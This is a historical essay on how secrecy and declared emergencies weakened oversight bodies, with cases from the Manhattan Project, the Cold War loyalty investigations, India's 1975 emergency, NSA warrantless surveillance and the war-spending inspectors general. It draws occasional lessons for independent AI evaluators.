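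But they worked for the organisation they were checking, and secrecy could keep safety knowledge from the people who needed it. The physicist Richard Feynman described an example in a 1975 lecture. Staff at the Tennessee plants were keeping uranium in solution without knowing that water reduces the amount needed for a chain reaction, because the army had not told them enough about the physics. A visiting scientist from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, noticed the danger. The army agreed to share the information after Feynman said that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plants' safety. Feynman was a skilled storyteller recalling events from thirty years earlier, so the details deserve some caution.

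The internal safety system failed worst in its treatment of hospital patients. Doctors wanted to use urine tests to estimate how much plutonium a worker had absorbed, so they needed to know how fast the body excretes it. Between April 1945 and July 1947, researchers injected plutonium into 18 patients in Tennessee, New York, Illinois and California. The first was Ebb Cade, a construction worker hospitalized after a car crash.

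The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reconstructed these events in its 1995 final report. President Clinton had appointed the committee after a newspaper identified some of the patients. The committee concluded that the patients could expect no medical benefit and that, with one possible exception, none had given informed consent.

Wartime urgency explains less of this than it might seem to, because 15 of the 18 injections came after Japan surrendered. In 1947 officials of the new Atomic Energy Commission also kept reports of human experiments secret for fear of lawsuits and public anger. The doctors had a legitimate aim, to protect workers, but they pursued it by experimenting on patients. Nobody in the project had the job of protecting those patients, who could not complain about an experiment they did not know had happened.

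### Protests before Hiroshima

Some scientists objected to the government's plans for using the bomb. They objected more to policy than to technical safety, but they were the project's closest equivalent to whistleblowers. Historians can trace almost everyone who handled their papers.

A committee of seven at the Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, finished a report on 11 June 1945. The committee warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make a nuclear arms race more likely, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Franck took the report to Washington the next day but was unable to see Stimson, so he left it with Stimson's office. An aide referred the question to four scientific advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. They replied on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Teaching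 American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* reprints their recommendations.

Franck's group was probably too late in any case. The Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb, had already recommended using it against Japan without warning. Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report* describes Stimson briefing Truman on the committee's views on 6 June, five days before Franck's report was ready. The report then went for review to the committee's four advisers, who had helped to form the advice it challenged. The committee confirmed that advice on 21 June.

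Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group, then petitioned the president. In a petition dated 17 July, with 70 signatures from the Chicago laboratory, he asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on terms that the United States had published in detail. Szilard had also sought support at Los Alamos, but Edward Teller declined in a letter that Wellerstein reproduces. Teller did not think it his place to object to how the military used the weapon. He felt entitled to pursue only the lifting of secrecy, so that the public could learn the broad facts.

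Because the petition was about a secret weapon, Szilard had to send it through official channels. Groves received it on 25 July but did not forward it to Stimson's office until 1 August. Truman was in Germany for the Potsdam conference and then at sea, and he had not seen the petition when the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

Truman would probably not have changed his mind about using the bomb even if Groves had not delayed the objections. *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a newspaper account from 1963, reports that a few objections did get through, including one from Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, who wanted to warn Japan first. The decision still stood. Groves's delay is therefore good evidence that the reporting channel failed, but weak evidence that a better one would have changed the outcome.

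### Reactor safety after the war

Scientists had more influence once they could speak in public. In October 1945 Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have created an atomic commission with sweeping powers. Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill* records complaints from many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, who feared that the bill would let the army keep control in peacetime. They lobbied for a rival bill, and the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put the programme under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

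The act required the commission to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed". The committee had a legal right to information and a staff to study it, whereas the seven leaders of 1944 had depended on what officials chose to tell them. However, the act kept most knowledge about atomic weapons secret by default, and it made the commission responsible for both developing atomic energy and keeping it safe.

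In 1947 the commission set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee, with Teller as chairman, to advise it on the dangers of new reactors. The committee wanted them far from towns. In 1950 it suggested an exclusion zone around each reactor with a radius in miles of

**R = 0.01 × √P,**

where P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A reactor producing 10,000 kilowatts would need a mile of empty land on every side, and one producing a million kilowatts would need ten miles. Reactor designers found this very cautious. But the committee did affect decisions, and its objections to a large test reactor near Chicago helped to persuade the commission to open a remote testing station in Idaho.

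Such advice was harder to accept when private companies wanted to build near their customers. In 1956 a group led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Fermi reactor, a new design cooled by liquid sodium, about 30 miles from Detroit. The safeguard committee, by then the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, wrote on 6 June that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run on that site without endangering the public.

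Eleven years after the war, the commission was still keeping safety findings to itself. It withheld the report and issued a construction permit in August. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, had told Congress about the advisers' doubts. When Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the joint committee, asked to see the report, the commission offered it only if he would keep it confidential, and he refused. Hiding a final opinion about a civilian power station is hard to justify, even though advisers may well speak more frankly in private.

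In 1957, Congress gave the advisory committee a basis in law through the Price-Anderson Act, which is better known for limiting the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The act required the committee to review every application for a power reactor and required its reports to be public, except for classified material. The commission still appointed the members and could reject their advice, but it could no longer do so in secret.

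The Fermi reactor went ahead, and the Supreme Court upheld its permit in 1961. In 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The accident does not prove that the advisers were right in 1956, since they had asked for more evidence and had not predicted that particular failure.

### How the bodies compare

Britain's House of Commons handled secret findings differently. Its Select Committee on National Expenditure examined war spending from 1939 to 1945 and published about a hundred reports. It could look for savings but not question the government's policy. When publication might help the enemy, it could send a secret memorandum to the prime minister instead. Members could then raise a defect in a weapon without making it public, but they had to report it to the head of the government they were checking. This procedure did not help them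 oversee the British atomic programme, which ministers hid even from most of the War Cabinet.

| Body | Access | Independence | Reporting | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truman Committee, open production | Good | Strong; only the Senate could end it | Public hearings and reports | Changed contracts and exposed bad engines |
| Truman Committee, Hanford | Refused | Unchanged | Nothing to report | None |
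| Seven briefed legislators | Briefings only | Weak; they had agreed to help with the secrecy | None | Could have refused the money, but did not |
| Project health staff | Good on their own sites | None; they worked for the project | Up the chain of command only | Limited workers' exposure; failed patients |
| Franck Report and Szilard petition | Partial | None | Up the chain of command, and late | None visible |
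| Reactor advisers, 1956 | Good | Weak; the commission appointed them and could dissolve the committee | Withheld | The permit went ahead |
| Reactor advisers, after 1957 | Good, by statute | Better; only Congress could abolish the committee | Public, except classified parts | Advice only, but hard to ignore quietly |
| British committee | Good on open spending | Fairly strong; the Commons appointed it | Public reports or secret memoranda | Some savings, no say on policy |

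The Truman Committee is evidence against the theory that leaders override any check they see as an obstacle. Senior officials saw it as one at the start of a total war, yet it kept working. For Hanford, it kept its legal powers but provided no oversight in practice. A statute or resolution can thus keep an overseer in existence without giving it access to what it oversees. The reactor advisers had the opposite problem in 1956, when they could see what they needed but could not publish.

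Secrecy is the most likely reason for the difference between Lockland and Hanford, though the two cases differed in other ways too. The bomb had Roosevelt's personal backing and a higher priority than almost anything else. Truman also chose to trust Stimson. A more stubborn chairman might have learned more, or might have lost the committee its support in the Senate.

A handful of cases also cannot show how often wartime oversight works. Historians wrote about the Truman Committee partly because it did well, and a committee that faded away after six months leaves a much smaller record. The reactor advisers gained their legal standing in peacetime, so their history shows how Congress can repair a check but not whether the repair would hold in a war. The records also took decades to open. A researcher in 1944 with only published reports would have concluded that the Truman Committee passed all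 four tests, because the telephone call and the refused visit were both secret.

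## Loyalty investigations of scientists and their effect on independent advice

During World War II, US officials prevented oversight of the atomic bomb project by keeping it secret. During the Cold War, the government investigated the scientists who advised it. Some advisers lost their posts as a result, and an investigation could make colleagues more cautious even when it cleared the accused. But a few scientists had spied for the Soviet Union, so the government had good reason to check the people it trusted with secrets.

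### How the loyalty programme worked

President Truman started the programme by executive order on 21 March 1947. It covered civilian employees throughout the executive branch, whether or not they handled secrets. The text, in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 9835*, sets out these steps:

1. Agencies sent the FBI the names of all their staff to compare with its records. For new recruits, investigators also searched police and military files, and those of the House Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC), and asked schools and former employers.
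2. Anything damaging about a recruit's loyalty led to a full investigation. For existing staff, the head of the agency decided how far to go.
3. An accused employee received written charges, but only in as much detail as the agency thought security allowed.
4. A board of at least three people from the employee's own agency heard the case. The employee could bring a lawyer and witnesses.
5. The employee could appeal to the head of the agency and then to a central Loyalty Review Board, which could only give advice.

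The worst weakness of the loyalty investigations was their handling of evidence. Employees had no right to see the FBI's file or question its informants. The FBI could withhold informants' names from the agency deciding the case if it gave the agency enough information to judge their reliability. An employee might therefore have to rebut a claim from someone neither the employee nor the board could identify. Boards could also count against an employee any "sympathetic association" with a group that the attorney general had listed as subversive.

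The rules then became stricter twice.

| | 1947 order | 1951 amendment | 1953 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for removal | Reasonable grounds to believe the person disloyal | Reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty | Employment not "clearly consistent" with national security |
| Final decision | Head of the agency | Head of the agency | Head of the agency |
| Appeal outside the agency | Loyalty Review Board | Loyalty Review Board | None |

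Under the 1951 standard in *Executive Order 10241* (Truman Library), a board that could not decide whether an employee was loyal had grounds to remove them. President Eisenhower's *Executive Order 10450* of April 1953 (The American Presidency Project) extended the inquiry from loyalty to general reliability. Its criteria included heavy drinking and "sexual perversion", and officials used the latter to dismiss gay employees. The order also required agencies to reconsider people they had already fully investigated and cleared under a looser standard. A 1950 statute still gave most permanent staff a hearing inside their own agency.

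The courts did little to help at first. John Peters, a Yale professor of medicine, advised the Public Health Service on research grants for a few days a year and saw no classified material. His agency's board cleared him, but the Loyalty Review Board reopened the case and barred him, partly on the word of informants, some of whom even the board could not identify. In *Peters v. Hobby* (1955), the Supreme Court ruled for Peters only because the Loyalty Review Board had no power to reopen a case he had won. The justices did not decide whether he had a right to confront his accusers.

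### How many people lost their jobs

The Truman Library quotes an estimate that, between 1947 and 1956, agencies screened over five million workers and dismissed 2,700, while another 12,000 resigned. That is about one dismissal for every 1,850 people screened, and more than four resignations for each dismissal.

In earlier counts, too, far more people resigned than were found disloyal or dismissed. According to Time's *Some Were Disloyal*, the government had cleared 2.1 million employees and investigated another 6,344 more closely. Loyalty boards had decided 1,092 cases and found 59 people disloyal, while 883 had resigned rather than face a hearing. Another 44 merely shared a name with a suspect. *Loyalty Boards in U.S* (1951), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported 308 dismissals and 3,103 resignations during investigations by April 1951.

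The resignations are hard to interpret because some people may have had something to hide, while others may have been unable to afford a lawyer or risk a scandal. The dismissals don't show how many people were disloyal either. The Civil Service Commission later reported that 8,008 "security risks" had left the government, but 5,912 of those cases had nothing to do with loyalty, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*. None of these figures counts scientists separately, and none could measure the advice that people decided not to give.

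### Edward Condon and repeated clearance

In 1945 the physicist Edward Condon became director of the National Bureau of Standards, which maintained the nation's units of measurement and tested products for other agencies. The bureau later became NIST, which houses the government's AI evaluators. Condon also helped draft the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control. Representative J. Parnell Thomas, one of the law's fiercest opponents, became chairman of HUAC in 1947.

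On 1 March 1948 HUAC issued a report calling Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Wang (2001) explains in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* that the report accused him of nothing illegal. It based its claim on the people he knew and the groups he belonged to, including a society that exchanged published research with Soviet scientists. HUAC quoted an FBI letter which said that Condon had been in contact with an alleged spy, but left out the next sentence, which said there was no evidence that the contacts were related to espionage.

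The Commerce Department's loyalty board had cleared Condon a week before the report came out, and the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him a few months later. Truman defended him in public and refused to give Congress his loyalty file, even after the House voted to demand it. The refusal protected Condon from further selective quotation, but it let HUAC suggest that the worst evidence was still hidden.

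Repeated clearances did not end the case against Condon. In 1951 a member of HUAC revived the charges just as the new loyalty standard obliged the Commerce Department to review him again. He left that August for a well-paid job at Corning Glass Works. In 1954 the navy cleared him for a secret project, then withdrew the clearance after a newspaper reported it, and Vice President Nixon took credit for the withdrawal while campaigning. Four different boards had cleared Condon by then. He gave up seeking clearance in December, and New York University soon withdrew an offer to chair its physics department amid rumours that hiring him would cost it federal money.

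Wang gives no example of the bureau changing a scientific finding because of these attacks. They more likely harmed recruitment. In a document reproduced in World History Commons' *National Academy of Sciences objects to political persecution of Condon, 1948*, members of the Academy warned that public smears could make it harder to recommend scientists for government posts. They were defending a colleague, but their prediction was plausible, since the government had failed to keep Condon himself.

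### Allen Astin and the battery additive

Condon's successor, Allen Astin, lost the same job in 1953, though nobody questioned his loyalty. The pressure on him was commercial and political.

The dispute over AD-X2 began under Condon. Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, sold AD-X2 as a mixture of salts that supposedly revived old car batteries. The bureau tested it and found no benefit. In 1950 Condon broke with the bureau's usual practice by letting a business association publish a statement that named the product. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, an official history, describes Ritchie's campaign against the finding over the next few years. His many satisfied customers included a company on whose board Sinclair Weeks sat. In January 1953 Weeks became secretary of commerce, with authority over the bureau.

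In February the Post Office, relying on the bureau's tests, ordered Ritchie's mail stopped for fraud. It suspended the order three days later at the request of Weeks and a senator. In March the Commerce Department told the bureau to stop giving out information about battery additives and asked Astin to resign. As director, Astin served at the president's pleasure, so he had no civil service protection. Weeks told a Senate committee that the bureau had not been objective enough, because it ignored "the play of the market place".

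Weeks was right that a government laboratory's mistake can ruin a small company, which may not have the money to fight back. That was a reason to have somebody check the tests, but Weeks removed the director without doing so first.

He suspended the dismissal on 17 April, the day before it was due to take effect. Newspapers and scientific societies had protested, and as many as 400 of the bureau's staff had threatened to leave. Many worked on weapons, and their chief warned that losing them could set back the guided missile programme. AI evaluators might have similar leverage because AI companies would gladly hire them, but only if officials wanted to keep them.

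Pressure also came from a committee of outside scientists that the bureau's statute required. Weeks needed credible people to review the bureau, and one member of the committee, Detlev Bronk, was also president of the National Academy of Sciences. Bronk refused to let the Academy examine the battery tests unless Astin stayed on temporarily. Weeks agreed, and in August he reinstated Astin permanently. The Academy's reviewers endorsed the tests in October.

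While the dispute continued, the American Physical Society declared that scientists must work "without shading" their conclusions under pressure (quoted in APS News' *This Month in Physics History*, 2024). Martin (2025), a historian writing in Physics Today, argues that scientists won by organising politically rather than by proving their facts, and that Astin's reserve made him easier to defend than the outspoken Condon. The type of accusation probably mattered too, because other chemists could repeat a battery test, whereas Condon could not disprove an anonymous claim about his friends.

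Astin kept his post, but his finding had little lasting effect. The Post Office permanently cancelled its fraud order, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint against Ritchie in 1956. As far as NIST's historians could tell, the Commerce Department never lifted its ban on distributing the bureau's battery reports. The bureau had regained its independence on this subject, but not its ability to report or to affect decisions. In September 1953 the government also moved about 2,000 weapons staff to the armed forces, on the advice of a review committee that thought their presence distorted the bureau's work. The move may have been sensible, but it removed the people whose threat to resign had most alarmed officials.

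The bureau's scientists had meanwhile put the additive into three battery cells and left three others untreated. After ten and a half years, the treated cells had 3.5% of the capacity of the untreated ones. Six cells are too few to prove much, but the result did not favour AD-X2.

### J. Robert Oppenheimer and advice as evidence

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, later chaired the General Advisory Committee, which Congress had created to give the Atomic Energy Commission scientific advice. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet nuclear test, the committee unanimously opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Nobody had a workable design, and the members feared a weapon with no limit on how many civilians it could kill. President Truman overruled them in January 1950. Up to this point the arrangement had worked as it should, with advisers speaking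 frankly and an elected president deciding.

Oppenheimer knew that an accusation could damage a scientist's career. According to the American Institute of Physics, he testified privately to the House Un-American Activities Committee in 1949 about a former student, Bernard Peters (no relation to the Yale professor). A local newspaper soon printed parts of the testimony, which made Peters fear for his job and appalled the physicist Edward Condon.

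In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that J. Robert Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. The Atomic Energy Commission's letter of charges listed his communist friends and relatives, most of whom officials had known about for years, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Before the hearing, its members read FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. His chief lawyer had no security clearance and had to leave the room when the discussion turned to secret matters. The FBI was also listening to Oppenheimer's telephone calls and giving the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, information about Oppenheimer's talks with his lawyers.

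Some of the charges against Oppenheimer had substance. In 1943 a friend had told him about a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. He refused, but he waited months to report the conversation and then lied to security officers about it, which could reasonably worry an official. The board concluded by two votes to one that he was loyal but should not have a clearance, and the majority cited his attitude to the hydrogen bomb as one reason.

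The commission agreed with the board by four votes to one on 29 June, the day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract ran out. The government could have just stopped asking for his advice, so the ruling added little to security. The majority wrote that he had been entitled to his view of the hydrogen bomb, and based its decision on his character and associations. Formally, he did not lose his clearance for giving unwelcome advice. But any scientist who had read the charges and the board's reasoning had cause to fear that frank advice might later be used as evidence against them.

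In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967. She vacated it because the commission had broken its own rules, and she did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance.

### How McCarthy used the Truman Committee's successor

The Truman Committee's successor, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, kept a staff and the power to summon witnesses. After Republicans won the Senate in 1952, Joseph McCarthy became its chairman and used it mainly to hunt for communists.

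Truman had sought unanimous reports from members of both parties, but McCarthy often questioned witnesses in closed sessions with no other senator present, then gave reporters his own account of their testimony. In July 1953 the Democratic members walked out because he claimed sole control over hiring staff, and they stayed away until January. During those months he investigated the army's Signal Corps laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, where engineers worked on radar. The army suspended dozens of civilian employees and later reinstated most of them. The investigation led to no espionage charges.

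McCarthy's subcommittee passed all four tests of survival. It had access to witnesses, the army could not dismiss its members, it reported constantly, and officials acted on its claims. The tests measure whether an overseer has the means to do its job, so they cannot show that its chairman is using those means for something else. In this case, a better warning sign was that the subcommittee had lost every member who might have disagreed with McCarthy.

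The subcommittee recovered after Democrats won back the Senate in November 1954 and McCarthy lost the chair. The Senate censured him that December. A body may return to its work if its parent institution can replace its leaders, but this came too late for engineers who had lost their reputations and gone a year without pay.

### The case for vetting

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and probably saved Soviet scientists a good deal of time. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. No government could responsibly give up background checks after such a case.

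But Fuchs's case only weakly supports the loyalty programme. British security officers had cleared him several times despite reports of his communist past, and the Americans relied on their assurances. Codebreakers exposed him by deciphering Soviet messages. The case supports more careful checks on people who hold dangerous secrets, but not on millions of clerks or on a medical adviser who saw no secrets.

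*Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026) is mostly about discrimination, but it mentions two recent cases. Officers arrested Zheng Zaosong at Boston's airport with 21 vials of biological material, and the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber hid the fact that a Chinese recruitment programme was funding him. Agencies are entitled to know who else pays the scientists they fund. An AI evaluator with access to an unreleased model would be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service, so some vetting of its staff is hard to argue against.

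### What investigations did to research after 2018

The Justice Department ran its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, from 2018 to 2022. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, also began asking universities about undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the known NIH cases involved 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases concerned money or activities in China. Some scientists lost grants or jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation.

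Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, looked for effects well beyond those 214 people. They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. They then calculated

**effect = change in the group with Chinese co-authors − change in the comparison group.**

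Citations fell in both groups after 2018 because newer papers have had less time to be cited. On a logarithmic scale, the average change was −0.96 for scientists with Chinese co-authors and −0.87 for the others. The difference of −0.09 means citations fell about 9% further in the first group. Adjusting for earlier productivity and Asian heritage raised the estimate to about 10%. The number of papers in medicine and the life sciences fell by only about 2%.

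Even if all 214 investigated scientists were in the first group, they would make up only 0.6% of it, so most of the people in the estimate had never faced an investigation. The researchers interviewed twelve scientists, who described lost grants, fewer students and a reluctance to start projects with Chinese partners. China's pandemic restrictions also disrupted joint work and could explain part of the decline, but the decline began in 2019, before those restrictions. Citations may also have fallen because other scientists became less willing to cite these authors, which would not mean their research was worse.

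*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied a wider range of sciences and matched 6,926 scientists who had Chinese co-authors with 13,685 similar scientists who did not. After 2018, those with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the others, perhaps partly because some stopped applying. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a study of American scientists of Chinese origin, found that some were thinking of avoiding federal grants, especially those in engineering and computer science.

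The evidence on departures is less certain. Li and colleagues found that 92% of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were still publishing at the end of 2021, compared with 95% of the others. They counted anyone who went three years without a paper as having stopped, so that group includes people who retired or moved into industry. Jia and colleagues used the addresses on papers to track moves abroad and found only suggestive evidence that scientists with Chinese ties left the United States more often.

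Computer science is the field closest to AI evaluation, but the data there are weaker. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) describes 1,078 American computer science professors of Chinese descent, about half of whom had started since 2018. Growth alone could explain that share, which the paper treats as a sign that tensions had driven out older colleagues. The paper reports growth of about 10% a year, and at that rate 49% of the group would have joined in the last seven years even if nobody had left (1 − 1/1.1⁷).

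None of these studies measured advice to governments. The closest evidence is that scientists with Chinese co-authors moved further from their old research topics than the comparison group. Those who switched mostly avoided losing federal funding, except in the fields with the highest dropout rates, which included nanotechnology and digital hardware. If experts leave sensitive subjects, a government has fewer independent people to consult about them. Classified testing of AI models makes this worse, because every tester needs a clearance.

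## Auditors, inspectors and courts under declared emergencies since 1975

A government with emergency powers can disable a court or an auditor in days, whereas loyalty investigations took years to weaken independent advice, mostly by making people cautious. Six episodes since 1975 range from a supreme court that gave up reviewing detentions to a government that had to hold an inquiry into its own conduct.

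### India, 1975 to 1977

On 12 June 1975 a judge in Allahabad found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of breaking election law and barred her from elected office for six years. Thirteen days later India's president, on her advice, declared an emergency, citing "internal disturbance". The main checks on her were the opposition, the press and the courts, all of which had constitutional backing.

The police arrested opposition leaders overnight. According to a factsheet from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, from 26 June censors had to approve every newspaper before publication, and the government detained nearly 35,000 people without trial. On 27 June a presidential order stopped anyone from going to court to enforce the rights to equality, life and liberty, and protection against arbitrary arrest.

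The courts resisted for a while. Detainees applied for habeas corpus, an order that makes the state justify a detention before a judge. High courts in Allahabad, Bombay, Delhi, Karnataka and elsewhere decided that they could still check whether a detention order was lawful (their rulings appear in Manupatra's *Additional District Magistrate, Jabalpur Vs. Shivakant Shukla*). The government appealed, and during the hearing Justice H.R. Khanna asked the attorney general whether anyone would have a remedy if a policeman killed a man out of spite. The attorney general replied that nobody would while the emergency lasted. On 28 April 1976 the Supreme Court accepted the government's position by four votes to one.

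Khanna was the dissenter. According to LegalFly's case summary, *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla (1976)*, his dissent kept him from becoming chief justice. In January 1977 the government appointed a more junior judge from the majority instead, and Khanna resigned.

India's Supreme Court kept its judges, and its budget didn't depend on an annual vote. In November 1975 it struck down part of a constitutional amendment, though it upheld Indira Gandhi's election in the same case. But it also ruled that no court could look into a detention, and the government controlled judges' promotions. For detainees, the court existed in form only, and Dyzenhaus would call their situation a black hole because no law applied to them.

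Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost. The new government told the lower house of parliament that a "fear psychosis" had kept most victims silent, and that it hoped to have an inquiry's findings within six months (Lok Sabha, 1977). J.C. Shah, a retired chief justice, led the inquiry. The Archives of Contemporary India, which holds material from it, dates its start to 28 May 1977 and the last of its three reports to 6 August 1978, more than 14 months later. Gandhi refused to testify under oath. When ministers presented the first two reports in May 1978, a member of the upper house called them "a bogus report" (Rajya Sabha, *Interim Reports of Shah Commission*, 1978).

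The Shah Commission could summon officials and publish its findings, which nobody had been able to do during the emergency. However, it existed only because Gandhi lost an election she could have postponed. After she won the next one in 1980, the prosecutions collapsed, and copies of the reports became so scarce that The Hindu's *A historical document on Emergency* refers to their reported "loss".

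A 1978 constitutional amendment lasted much better. It replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for an emergency and protected the right to life and liberty from suspension. In a 2017 privacy case, the Supreme Court overruled its 1976 decision. The judge who wrote the leading opinion was the son of one of the four judges in the 1976 majority. *Habeas Corpus Case and Its Culmination* (Mehrotra, 2018) treats the 2017 case as the end of the matter.

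### American surveillance after September 2001

President Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In October he secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international calls and messages without an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Congress had created that court in 1978 to approve such wiretaps, in a statute that allowed 15 days of surveillance without a court order after a declaration of war.

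The White House abolished none of the existing checks. It decided who could know about the programme. In their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), the inspectors general of five agencies describe how few people that was:

- Only the presiding judge of the surveillance court knew. The digital rights group EFF, drawing on a leaked NSA report, describes how the judge read the president's authorisation in August 2002 but could not copy it or discuss it with colleagues.
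- Until May 2003, three people at the Justice Department knew, apart from those at the FBI. One was John Yoo, who wrote the legal opinions alone. Yoo's supervisor had no idea that the programme existed.
- Officials gave members of Congress and their staff 17 briefings in the four years before the press exposed the programme. As with the seven legislators who knew about the atomic bomb, the briefers were the people who wanted to carry on.

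The NSA's inspector general, Joel Brenner, writes in *Reflections on the IG's Role, Stellarwind, and the Information Sharing Fiasco* that he learned of the Stellarwind programme ten months after it began. The agency's director let him read the president's authorisations but told him not to copy them. Brenner copied them anyway and locked them in a safe, because he did not think he could oversee a programme without a record of its terms. Neither he, the director nor the agency's chief lawyer saw Yoo's legal opinion, so the people best able to spot any factual mistakes in it could not check it.

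Brenner's staff asked for written rules and a record of who had approved each interception and why. The programme's managers stalled. One told him angrily that they were chasing people who planted roadside bombs and that his requests could wait. Brenner answered that the secret would come out one day, Congress would call them to testify, and they would need those records. After that, they began to cooperate. An AI evaluator facing an impatient ministry might do well to make the same argument, since good records also protect the officials.

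Each authorisation of the programme lasted about 45 days, and intelligence analysts wrote a threat assessment before every renewal. CIA lawyers checked the early drafts and asked for more if the case wasn't compelling. Staff came to call the assessments "scary memos" and understood that the president would probably renew the programme if the memos described a threat. He renewed it about 40 times in just over five years. A time limit does little to restrain a government when the official who holds the power also decides whether to extend it, which is why Rossiter and Ackerman wanted someone else to make that decision.

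The most effective resistance came from the Justice Department. After Yoo left in May 2003, two other lawyers, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, gained access to his opinions and found that they misdescribed some of the surveillance and left out the 15-day rule. In March 2004, while Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care, his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the next renewal. Vice President Cheney told Comey that he was risking thousands of lives. On the evening of 10 March, the White House counsel and chief of staff took the document to Ashcroft's hospital bed, where Ashcroft told them that Comey was in charge.

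Bush renewed the programme the next day with his own counsel's signature instead. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, drafted resignation letters. On 17 March Bush agreed to change some activities and end others.

No law required the attorney general's certification, so this was formally the weakest check of all. It had force because several senior officials were ready to resign together, less than eight months before a presidential election. The signature was also useful to the government. The White House counsel told investigators that it was important for the private companies involved to know that the attorney general had approved. But the lawyers could object only after they were told about the secret programme, which for most of them was more than two years after it began. They left most of it running.

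The surveillance court continued to exist, but it had no real control over this programme until 2007, when the government moved the publicly known part of the surveillance under the court's orders. Brenner's office was more effective, since it saw a good deal and improved the agency's records, but it could tell almost nobody outside. The public learned of the programme only in December 2005, when the New York Times revealed part of it. In 2008 Congress gave the government wider powers to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the acknowledged part of the programme. The same law ordered the inspectors general to investigate the programme.

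They interviewed about 200 people. Ashcroft, Yoo and three other former officials declined or did not reply. The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on one lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate", and found that the intelligence had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. CIA officers complained that too few working analysts had clearance to use the programme, so the secrecy that kept overseers out also made it less useful. The full report stayed secret until 2015, when, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2019), a lawsuit by the New York Times led to the release of only part of it.

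Inspectors general have one advantage over courts in such cases. Sinnar (2012), who studied five of their investigations after 2001, points out that they can see material that the government could keep from a judge as a state secret. But they can only make recommendations, and Sinnar's longer article, *Protecting Rights from Within*, stresses that they rely on agencies and Congress to act. Radsan and a co-author were less favorable about the CIA's inspector general, whose office has its own statute. They thought the statute had sometimes helped the office assert its independence, but that the office had exposed no major failing that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

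### War spending in Iraq and Afghanistan

The United States spent tens of billions of dollars rebuilding Iraq and about $148 billion on Afghanistan, much of it through rushed contracts in places where auditors could not travel safely. Congress passed laws that created and separately funded a special inspector general for each country.

The office for Iraq began in 2004 under Stuart Bowen, a former aide to President Bush. After the office issued a series of critical audits, Congress slipped a clause into a defence bill in autumn 2006 that would close it on 1 October 2007 and hand its work to the inspectors general of three agencies. The Washington Times (2006) reported that the Bush administration had asked for this. The same bill also widened the office's remit for its last year, according to Government Executive's *Iraq reconstruction oversight office to expand, then disband* (2006).

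Senators from both parties objected, and the office was safe within about two months. ENR's *Congress Votes to Keep Iraq Watchdog on the Job* (2006) describes the new law, which kept the office open until ten months after the government had spent 80% of the reconstruction fund. This was a much better sunset clause because it tied the office's closing date to the spending it audited, so nobody could close it early by picking a convenient date. Later laws added more money to the calculation, and the office closed in 2013.

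The office of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) opened in 2008. No agency head could cancel one of its audits, and it could follow a project across several departments. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) is an unusually full account of what an auditor with this protection can do in a war, although it is the office's assessment of its own work.

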